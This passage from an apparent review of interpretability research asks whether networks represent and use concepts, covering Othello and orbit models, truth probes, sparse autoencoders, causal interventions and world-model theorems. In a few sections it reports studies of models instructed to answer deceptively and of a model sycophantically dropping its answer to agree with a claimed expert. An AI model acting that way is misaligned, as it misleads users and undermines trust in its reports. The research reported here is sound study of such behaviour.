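In earlier research, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025), on lists of moves. They found that trained probes could read the state of each square from its activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, is enough if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that the probe was 99% accurate for "mine" and "theirs" and about 74% accurate for black and white. A rule that ignores discs changing colour would do better than 74%, so only the 99% result is good evidence that the network computes the board.

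*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers have also changed the board represented in the network's activations, and that the network then predicts moves that are legal on the changed board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

These findings can be consistent with poor scores on the inductive bias probe, as Vafa and colleagues argue. A network's activations can contain the board, the order of the moves and the set of legal moves all at once. A linear probe shows that the board is there, while an inductive bias probe tests which of these properties the network relies on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues add that their method works whether the network encodes a disc as "mine" or as black, because it depends only on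 whether two inputs lead to the same board. But they trained their own networks, so a direct comparison would require running both tests on the same network.

### Why the orbit network may have failed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to design choices. The network of Vafa and colleagues had a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 7,000 bins along an axis. The lists were random at first, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the published network could recover a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only about 0.86. In the network's map of space, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with a poor map of space can hardly work out a force that depends on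 distance.

They studied how such a map forms by training small transformers on waves in one dimension. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Adding data eventually reduced the error less than this formula predicts, so using fewer bins was more effective.

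The network could still have had a good map despite the R² of 0.86. That figure covers only the lists of numbers at the network's input, and a linear probe would miss a map stored in a nonlinear form. The network also predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had some precise way of locating planets.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with coordinates, which are smooth because nearby positions have similar numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that coordinates worked less well than bins, apparently because small errors accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins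 for every amount of data they tried.

The improved network still did not represent force precisely. When it received up to 100 earlier positions, linear probes on its activations recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler would have.

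Force representations appeared when the researchers limited the network to the last two positions. In Newton's theory, two positions a short time Δ*t* apart are almost enough to predict the next:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. For example, suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is 1, and Δ*t* is 0.2. When the planet is at *x* = 1, its previous *x*-coordinate was 0.98. A straight line would take it to 1.02, and the sun's pull changes this by −0.04, giving the correct value of 0.98. A network that is given only two positions therefore needs the force or something equivalent to it. In this network, the R² for force rose to about 0.999, and that for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

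### Did the network find the concept, or did its designers supply it?

Liu and colleagues assumed only that nearby positions are similar, that inputs can be slightly wrong, and that the recent past is enough for prediction. They did not give the network the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Their assumptions were much weaker than those of Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravity from orbits in 2023 using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

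But the researchers chose a context of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown system would more likely choose the context length that predicts best. Here that was the longer context, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise, so they would have ended up with the model that fits ellipses. They would also have had to know to look for force in the activations. It seems that the designers supplied the form of the law, in which the next position depends only on the last two, and that the network found how the pull varies with position.

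The simulated world was also simpler than the original one because every planet orbited the same sun. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied tenfold, and two planets with the same position and velocity move differently around suns of different mass. With that data, the network would have needed at least a third position to estimate the sun's pull.

The evidence for force has a further problem. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe could therefore read the force along each axis from any activations that contain all three positions, even if the network never used the force. This problem doesn't apply to the total strength of the force, which the probes also recovered.

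*From Kepler to Newton* says in its conference abstract that its assumptions contain little knowledge of the law, but that learning the law without them is impossible. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because they cover only a few designs and other networks or training tasks might work without the assumptions.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would also predict situations unlike its training data. They did not test this or run the inductive bias probe on their networks. One possible test is to give a planet a sudden push mid-orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict poorly while those positions include some from before the push. A network that computes forces would need only two positions from after the push, provided the new orbit stays within the distances it trained on. Sending the planet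 closer to the sun than any in the training data would be a harder test, since the network would have to extrapolate the force law to shorter distances.

### When fine-tuning misses a concept the model has

A network might represent a concept and still fail the inductive bias probe, because fine-tuning may change the weights in a way that doesn't use the concept. Many different changes can fit 100 examples, and training tends to find an easy one. If the order of the moves is easier to use than the board, the fine-tuned network may rely on the order even though its activations represent the board. Fine-tuning could also damage what the network had learned, a concern that *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

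Vafa and colleagues can reply that people use large pretrained models mainly by adapting them to new tasks, so how a model behaves after adaptation is what matters. This is a good reply when the claim is that a concept will help with a new task, but a weaker one when the claim is that the model lacks the concept. One way to distinguish these claims is to freeze the network's weights and train only a small new output layer. If that succeeds where full fine-tuning fails, the network already had the concept and fine-tuning did not make use of it.

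Putting the examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, also avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues did this with three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt described the positions but referred to the forces only as "outcomes".

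The task is easy for anyone who recognises the law. In the researchers' sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. This product is constant throughout the orbit because neither mass changes. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

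Most of the models' predictions were poor. Across five solar systems, the formula search returned *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini and 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Since the masses are constant within a solar system, these formulas give the same force at every point in an orbit. The models had apparently picked up the typical size of the outcomes in each system but not how they depended on distance.

Newton's law must have appeared many times in these models' training data, and they could surely have stated it if asked. The experiment therefore suggests that they failed to identify where it applied, although writing out 450 numbers may also have caused some of the errors. Repeating the test with a prompt that calls the outcomes "gravitational forces" would help distinguish these explanations. Accurate predictions would then show that the models already had the concept and only needed a cue to use it.

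## Checking inside the model whether the concept is present and used

A network's behaviour alone often can't show whether it lacks a concept or fails to use it. Researchers who have access to the activations can look for the concept there, in five steps:

1. Train a probe to read the concept from the activations on familiar cases.
2. Run control tasks to check that the probe's success comes from the network.
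3. Test the probe on novel cases.
4. Intervene on the activations that the probe reads.
5. Check that the output changes as the concept predicts.

### Training a probe and running controls

Suppose the concept is truth, and the familiar cases are statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. The researcher gives each statement to a language model and records the activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. A linear probe computes

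probability of "true" = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)),

where training sets the weights *w*. These weights define a direction, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe considers the statement to be true.

If the probe correctly labels statements it was not trained on, the layer contains information about truth, or about something that accompanies truth in these statements. If the probe fails, the model may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at different depths of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on, while probes for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only in much later layers. A researcher who probed only an early layer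 might have wrongly concluded that the model does not represent whether a sum is correct.

A probe can also succeed by memorising, since activations have thousands of dimensions. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For example, a researcher could flip a coin for each city and give every statement about that city the resulting label. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them for new statements about the same cities has memorised which city got which label. If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right and only 60% of the random ones, most of its success comes from what the activations contain, but if it gets 93% of the random ones right, it could have reached 95% mostly by memorising. Running the same probe on an untrained network is also useful, because it shows how well the probe can do when the network has learned nothing.

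### When the probe reads something else

Passing the controls does not show which concept the probe detects. For example, "the statement is true" and "the city is in the country mentioned" have the same truth value for every statement of the form "The city of Paris is in France", but opposite truth values for every negated one, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Green and grue similarly disagree after date *t*.

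Poulis and colleagues tested this case. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on the simple statements were nearly perfect on similar ones, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, far worse than guessing. They ranked nearly all the false negated statements above the true ones, as a probe would if it detected whether the city and country match. Probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement correctly. The model therefore seems to compute truth, but in later layers than a test on statements like the training ones would suggest.

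If a probe passes on novel cases, the direction it reads still tracks the concept in cases of that kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not compute the concept on those cases, it may represent the concept along a different direction, or the probe may have read a substitute for the concept from the start. Training a second probe on some of the novel cases helps narrow this down. If that probe also fails, the model may not compute the concept on those cases.

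Poulis and colleagues made this comparison with counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The models' activations on the longer lists therefore contained some information about truth, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. With two cities, a model can check each one without keeping count, which may explain the difference. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models themselves could judge the statements correctly, and they used only models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

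### Truth probes in new domains

Other studies have tested whether a probe trained in one domain works in another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred well between three sets that mostly test general knowledge, but mostly failed to transfer to or from biology questions and maths problems. Even probes trained on six sets at once lost substantial accuracy on the seventh.

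*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found broader transfer in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four types. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, a user claimed expertise and stated an answer, and the model abandoned its own answer to agree. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies. The score on this second kind fits neither a probe that tracks literal truth, which would score close to 0, nor one that tracks honesty, which would score close to 1.

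A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which training on a single domain fails to find. They may be right, but the training data included examples from every test domain, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work in a new one. The seventh question set in Azizian's experiment tests this more directly, and the probes did poorly on it.

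Ying and colleagues also predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained in the new domain. This comparison helps explain transfer, but it can't be used to predict transfer in advance, because training the second probe requires labelled cases from the new domain.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more favourable result. On the academic questions of the MMLU benchmark, probes trained on simple factual statements generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. Clear-cut statements may simply be better training data. But a probe can outperform a weak one and still perform poorly, and Poulis and colleagues say the probes in this study transferred less well to question-answering benchmarks than to simple logical variations.

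### Do sparse autoencoders find better features?

A probe's direction may mix several concepts. Researchers have tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each set of activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as "mentions a living room". A probe built from a few such features might not depend on accidental details of its training set and might work better on novel cases.

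Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared plain probes with sparse-autoencoder probes on 113 classification tasks. Eight of the tasks also had shifted test sets, with changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain probes did better overall on the shifted sets, partly because some sparse-autoencoder features reflected accidents of the training data. In detecting the phrase "living room", for example, one of the eight selected features responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model rated most relevant raised the AUROC on the shifted test by 0.024.

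*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined whether a model represents that a question is answerable. On familiar questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate and plain probes about 90%. On unfamiliar questions, results varied widely, though a few features matched the plain probe. Features that generalize may exist, but a researcher would have to identify them before seeing the novel outcomes.

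### Intervening on what the probe reads

A probe that works on novel cases may still detect information the model does not use. To test this, a researcher can remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, or add more of it, then let the model continue and compare the effect on its output with the effect of random changes of a similar size. If the effect is no larger, the model probably does not depend on that direction, although it may have the same information elsewhere. If the effect is larger, the direction matters, but the researcher still has to check whether the output changes as the concept predicts.

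In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and studied a truth probe on it. They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

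The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The researchers selected the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, so those features should have larger effects. Both groups had some effect, so the results show a difference in degree.

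When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They take this consistency as evidence that the features cause the model's answers, but removing features that merely favour the word "True" would have the same effect. If the features represented truth, removing them should make the model's answers depend less on whether a statement is true, and the number of changed answers doesn't measure that.

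Ying and colleagues found that a direction can be useful for reading a concept from a model's activations without being useful for steering the model. They pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions and measured how likely the model was to give the correct answer to a factual question, relative to a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge. Still, the results suggest that the general direction may summarise several narrower ones without playing a role of its own.

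### Following one price through two checks

Adding or removing part of an activation can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by copying part of the activation from one input into the model's processing of another. Researchers can also predict its effects more precisely, by writing down an algorithm the model might be using and calculating what each intervention should do.

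*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called PriceTag, with questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5.00 and $9.00? Item: $7.50." The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound (7.50 > 5.00) and whether it is below the upper bound (7.50 < 9.00), and answers "yes" only if both are true.

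A model could get the same answers differently, for example by checking whether the price is within $2.00 of the midpoint, $7.00. No list of right answers could distinguish the two algorithms, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose a second question asks whether an item at $8.00 costs between $2.00 and $6.00. It passes the lower check and fails the upper one. If the model uses the two checks, copying them one at a time into the original question should have these effects:

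| | Lower check | Upper check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | true | true | yes |
| Second question | true | false | no |
| Original, with the second question's upper check | true | false | no |
| Original, with the second question's lower check | true | true | yes |

In the third row, the model should answer "no" although the prompt still describes an item within the range.

The researcher first has to find where the model stores each check. It is unlikely to be a single neuron, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction, or a small set of directions, across many neurons. With one direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

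new activation = *h*₁ + (*v*·*h*₂ − *v*·*h*₁)*v*,

where *h*₁ comes from the original question and *h*₂ from the second. For example, if *h*₁ measures 2 along *v* and *h*₂ measures −3, the swap moves *h*₁ by −5 along *v* and leaves everything else unchanged. DAS starts with a guess for *v*, makes swaps between many pairs of questions, and compares the model's answers with those the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts *v* to reduce the errors, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

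Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. A high value on new pairs is good evidence that the model uses the proposed variable at that location. A low value means the algorithm is wrong, the search covered the wrong location, or the model stores the variable nonlinearly. In Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. When the lower check failed, the model seemed to answer "no" without making the upper one. If so, it uses the concept of an upper bound only for some prices.

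### Predicting whether the model will be right

A model that makes both checks on familiar questions may fail to make them on unusual ones. Huang and colleagues developed two methods that predict whether the model's answer will be right by looking for such failures.

The stronger method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the checks still work when copied into other questions. Suppose a new question uses a different currency sign and the model answers "yes". If it used the algorithm, both checks came out true. The researcher copies the lower check into familiar questions that the model answered correctly, such as whether a $2.00 item costs between $4.00 and $8.00. The lower check was false there, so the copied "true" should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, which will be lower if the unusual sign disrupted the check.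 The researcher tests the upper check the same way.

Value probing takes less compute. It trains a small classifier on the located activations to tell "true" from "false" for each check, and uses the classifier's confidence on the new question as the score. Low confidence suggests that the model has not clearly determined whether the check is true or false. But the classifier may also be very confident about an activation unlike any in its training data, as ReLU networks can be about inputs far from theirs.

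Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks: PriceTag, picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming a city's country, MMLU questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. They made ten changes that left the logic of a task intact but lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding typing errors, writing names in Chinese or labelling the options "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on PriceTag:

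| Method | Familiar questions | Another currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Ordinary probe at the located checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

An ordinary probe did best on familiar questions but much worse after the change. Counterfactual simulation had the best result on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest when the model was less accurate. In the country task, the prompt contained two worked examples. When both were cities in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the AUROC was 0.90 for the model's confidence and 0.93 for counterfactual simulation. When both were cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for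 confidence fell to 0.69, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

The method requires a known mechanism, which limits its use. Anyone who can write down the PriceTag algorithm can also compute the right answer without the model. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how models choose between listed options, and on familiar questions counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810). Researchers have no comparable account of how a language model predicts the result of a drug trial. Even variables that strongly affect the output may not predict whether it is correct. Some in early layers hardly did, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

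The scores also rank answers without giving calibrated probabilities. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model got 91% of the questions with the new currency sign right, so a score of 0.8 could correspond to very different chances of being right in the test and in ordinary use. The method predicts whether the model will answer correctly, not what will happen in the world.

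### Less coherent activations for unfamiliar images

Even when nobody knows the mechanism, researchers can check whether examples of a category produce similar activations. In September 2026, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee did this in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* with two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The familiar categories were cats, dogs and cars. The unfamiliar ones, which are not ImageNet labels, were microscopy images and rangoli, decorative floor patterns from South Asia.

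For each category, the researchers averaged the activations of 100 images in the layer just before the classifier's output and rescaled the averages to add up to one. This "blueprint" gives each neuron *k* a typical share, *Q*(*k*). They rescaled each image's activations in the same way, to shares *P*(*k*), and measured the difference as

KL divergence = Σ *P*(*k*) ln[*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*)].

The result is zero when an image matches the blueprint exactly. If there were only two neurons, with values of 0.5 and 0.5 in the blueprint and 0.9 and 0.1 in the image, the result would be about 0.37.

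Rangoli and microscopy images differed much more from their blueprints than images of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The networks' labels for these images were also more varied. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of the rangoli images and 15% of the microscopy images, while over 75% of cat images got a cat label. Part of this gap arises because the researchers merged related labels, such as different breeds of cat, for the familiar categories.

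These results could mean that the networks have no single concept of rangoli, or only that rangoli patterns look more varied than cats. Comparing unfamiliar categories with equally varied familiar ones would help separate the two explanations. Scattered activations also don't show that a concept is unreadable, since a probe might still find a direction that all rangoli images share.

Ponde and colleagues also looked for shifts within a familiar category. Street scenes from Turkey differed more from a blueprint of Indian streets than other Indian scenes did, while standing cats fitted a blueprint of sleeping cats about as well as sleeping cats did. The street images came from separate collections, so differences between cameras may have contributed. A user would need to know whether images that fit their blueprint poorly are also the ones a network gets wrong, but the study did not test this.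 Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, come closer by comparing an image's activations across several layers with the typical pattern for the predicted label and using the match as a confidence score.

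## What the internal representation must contain

Probes and interventions can show that a network represents and uses a concept, but not whether that kind of concept is good enough for predicting novel cases. The network's predictions must at least rest on relations that still hold in the new cases. If those relations might fail, the network must also detect that a case is unfamiliar. A full causal model or a set of separate, reusable parts would help with more kinds of novelty, but a network can predict some novel outcomes well without either.

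### Stable cues and calibration in every domain

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) links calibration to the features a classifier relies on. The paper considers calibration separately in each of several domains, such as hospitals. Suppose a classifier gives many patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The features that led to the 90% prediction go with different rates of illness in the two hospitals, and the rate may be different again in a third.

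For example, suppose a network must recognise diseased leaves in photographs from two farms, and half the leaves are diseased. The farmers usually put diseased leaves on dark trays and healthy ones on white trays. The tray's colour matches the leaf's condition 90% of the time at farm A and 70% at farm B. Spots on the leaf match its condition 75% of the time at every farm. At a new farm, C, the workers usually use the trays the other way round, so the colour matches only 10% of the time. The table compares a classifier that uses only the tray with one that uses only the spots, both trained on equal numbers of photographs from A and B.

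| | Farm A | Farm B | A and B pooled | Farm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray: confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tray: accuracy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Tray: Brier score | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Spots: confidence | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Spots: accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Spots: Brier score | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On the pooled data, the tray classifier is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, so a researcher who looked only at those results would choose it. Checking each farm separately reveals errors of 10 points in opposite directions, which are a warning of the 70-point error at farm C.

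A real network would probably use both cues, which makes the problem harder to spot. If the cues err independently, a leaf with spots on a dark tray has a 92% chance of being diseased in the pooled data, 96% at farm A and 88% at farm B. A network that learned the pooled figure would be off by only 4 or 5 points at either farm, which is easy to miss in a small test, but the true figure at farm C is 25%.

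Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if each level of confidence corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every training domain. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every training domain is invariant, and that a single correction can calibrate any invariant classifier in all of those domains. No single correction could do this for the tray classifier, because its 80% confidence would have to become 90% at one farm and 70% at the other.

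They also prove a stronger result for linear classifiers whose inputs follow bell curves. If there are more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, a classifier that is calibrated in every training domain must ignore the unstable features, barring coincidences between domains. It will then stay calibrated in any new domain of the same sort. A similar theorem for models that predict numbers also covers causes that become more or less common from one domain to the next, as smoking might between hospitals.

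These theorems assume unlimited data, and a network with 1,000 unstable features would need more than 2,000 domains. They also assume that a new domain doesn't directly change how common the outcome is. If only 10% of the leaves at a new farm are diseased, a leaf with spots has a 25% chance of being diseased, but the classifier that uses only spots will still give it 75%. Many novel outcomes are rarer or more common than the familiar ones, so even a classifier that uses a stable cue may need a new base rate. A classifier that gives every leaf a 50% chance of disease also passes the test at farms A, B and C, even though it has no resolution.

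A flexible network can also pass the test without relying on stable features. If it can recognise each farm from the soil in the picture, it can give 90% at farm A and 70% at farm B. It is then calibrated at both farms while relying entirely on the tray, and it will fail at farm C. Large networks can adjust how they use one feature according to another in this way, which a linear classifier can't do. Good calibration in every training domain is therefore weaker evidence of stable features for a large network than the theorems might suggest.

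Wald and colleagues penalised networks for miscalibration in each training domain. On one task, detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital the network had not seen, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original networks varied widely between runs. Ordinary recalibration on pooled data raised it to 71.2%. That method leaves the ranking of the images essentially unchanged, so about half of the gain could have come from moving the cut-off between "tumour" and "no tumour", without any change in the features. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that, on simulated battles in the game StarCraft 2, its calibration corrections worked better when the classifiers used features chosen to be similar across game maps.

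### Adapting to interventions requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that makes decisions to score well on some measure, so a classifier counts. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. For example, spots on a leaf can be a stable sign of disease without causing it, so painting over them would not cure the leaf. The shifts are interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, or choosing at random between several such changes.

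The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent in a simulated world bets on "rain" or "no rain" and wins one point if it is right. A researcher wants to find *r*, the chance of rain after someone pushes a barometer's needle down. She tells the agent that the needle will be pushed down with probability *q*, leaving the weather alone, and that otherwise the simulator will make it rain. The chance of rain is then

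*qr* + (1 − *q*).

A perfect agent bets on rain as long as this is above one half, and switches to "no rain" when *q* passes 0.5/(1 − *r*). If the researcher raises *q* gradually and sees the agent switch at 0.714, she can work out that *r* = 0.3. She then repeats the test with the needle pushed up. If the agent switches at the same point, the needle has no influence on rain. If she lowers the air pressure instead and the switch moves to 0.909, the chance of rain has risen to 45%, so pressure influences rain. The full proof changes each variable while holding the others fixed, which identifies every variable's direct causes.

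An imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too late. If its bets never average more than 0.02 points below the best bet, the researcher can still tell that *r* is between 0.29 and 0.31. In general, when the shortfall is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make good decisions under these shifts.

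The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under all mixtures of interventions on the relevant variables, including variables it can't observe.
- The agent's decision does not change the environment variables that affect its score. Betting on rain, for example, does not change the weather.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.
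- The researcher knows how the decisions are scored.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and no exact coincidence hides an influence.

The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can adapt without being told could adapt just as well if it were told. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

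Records of how often spots and disease occur together generally can't show whether disease causes spots or spots cause disease. The theorem therefore implies that a network trained only on such records can't learn to adapt to every intervention unless it has other information about causes. Language models may do better because their training text includes reports of experiments in which people intervened.

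A network does not need a complete causal model to predict outcomes under a single kind of novelty. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer shifts to have learned less complete causal knowledge. For example, to predict the effect of a new fertiliser, a network needs the causal links that the fertiliser affects, but its model of how barometers relate to the weather can be wrong.

### Reaching varied goals requires a predictive model

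Many agents change their environment, often over a long series of actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which predicts the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

The proof again recovers probabilities from choices, this time by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can open a jammed door by turning its handle, which works 70% of the time. A simplified version of the test gives the robot two ways to succeed:

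- press a green button, then turn the handle 100 times and have the door open at most *k* times
- press a red button, then turn the handle 100 times and have the door open more than *k* times.

A competent robot presses red when *k* is 20 and green when *k* is 95. It switches at about 70, so a researcher can infer that each turn has roughly a 70% chance of opening the door. She doesn't need to ask the robot for a probability or look at its activations.

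If *P* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then

error in the recovered probability ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with *n* = 101 and a robot that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 7 percentage points. If the robot succeeds only half as often as the best, the limit rises to 9 points. With *n* = 11 and success at the original 90% level, the limit is 22 points. With long sequences of goals, even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model.

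The formula allows larger errors, relative to an event's probability, when the event is rare. If an action causes an accident 0.1% of the time, the permitted error in the first case is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability of the accident. An agent can therefore be good at reaching its goals and still badly misjudge how likely a rare disaster is.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect at goals for the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities. To open the door in one move, the robot needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will turn the handle if that works 70% of the time and pushing works 10%, and also if the figures are 7% and 1%.

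The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe the state, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent has at least two actions and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

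### Why the theorems don't settle the matter for a given language model

Both theorems apply only to agents that do nearly as well as the best possible agent across a large set of interventions or goals. Researchers have not shown that any general-purpose language model does this. They can calculate what the best possible agent would achieve in a small simulated world, but not in elections or drug development, where the probabilities also change over time.

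GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to what the second theorem requires, since the games are small, their rules are fixed, and winning takes many steps. But each game tests one way of winning, so a model could find a winning sequence and know little about moves it never needed. Researchers could apply the theorem more directly by setting many goals within the same game, including some that require the player to avoid winning.

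If a model met the condition, the theorems would show only that someone could calculate a world model from the agent's choices. They would not show that the network has a separate component for prediction, or that a probe could find one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. An enormous table of the best action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense, even though it would list only actions and no predictions of what will happen next.

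The agent's stated probabilities could also differ from those its choices imply. The robot might switch buttons at exactly the right point yet say, when asked, that the door opens 95% of the time. A test of predictive grip still has to score the forecasts directly.

The theorems are more useful for finding weaknesses. If an agent's choices imply a wrong causal link, the agent must make poor decisions under at least some interventions involving that link. Researchers can look for those cases first.

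### Reusable parts and fractured representations

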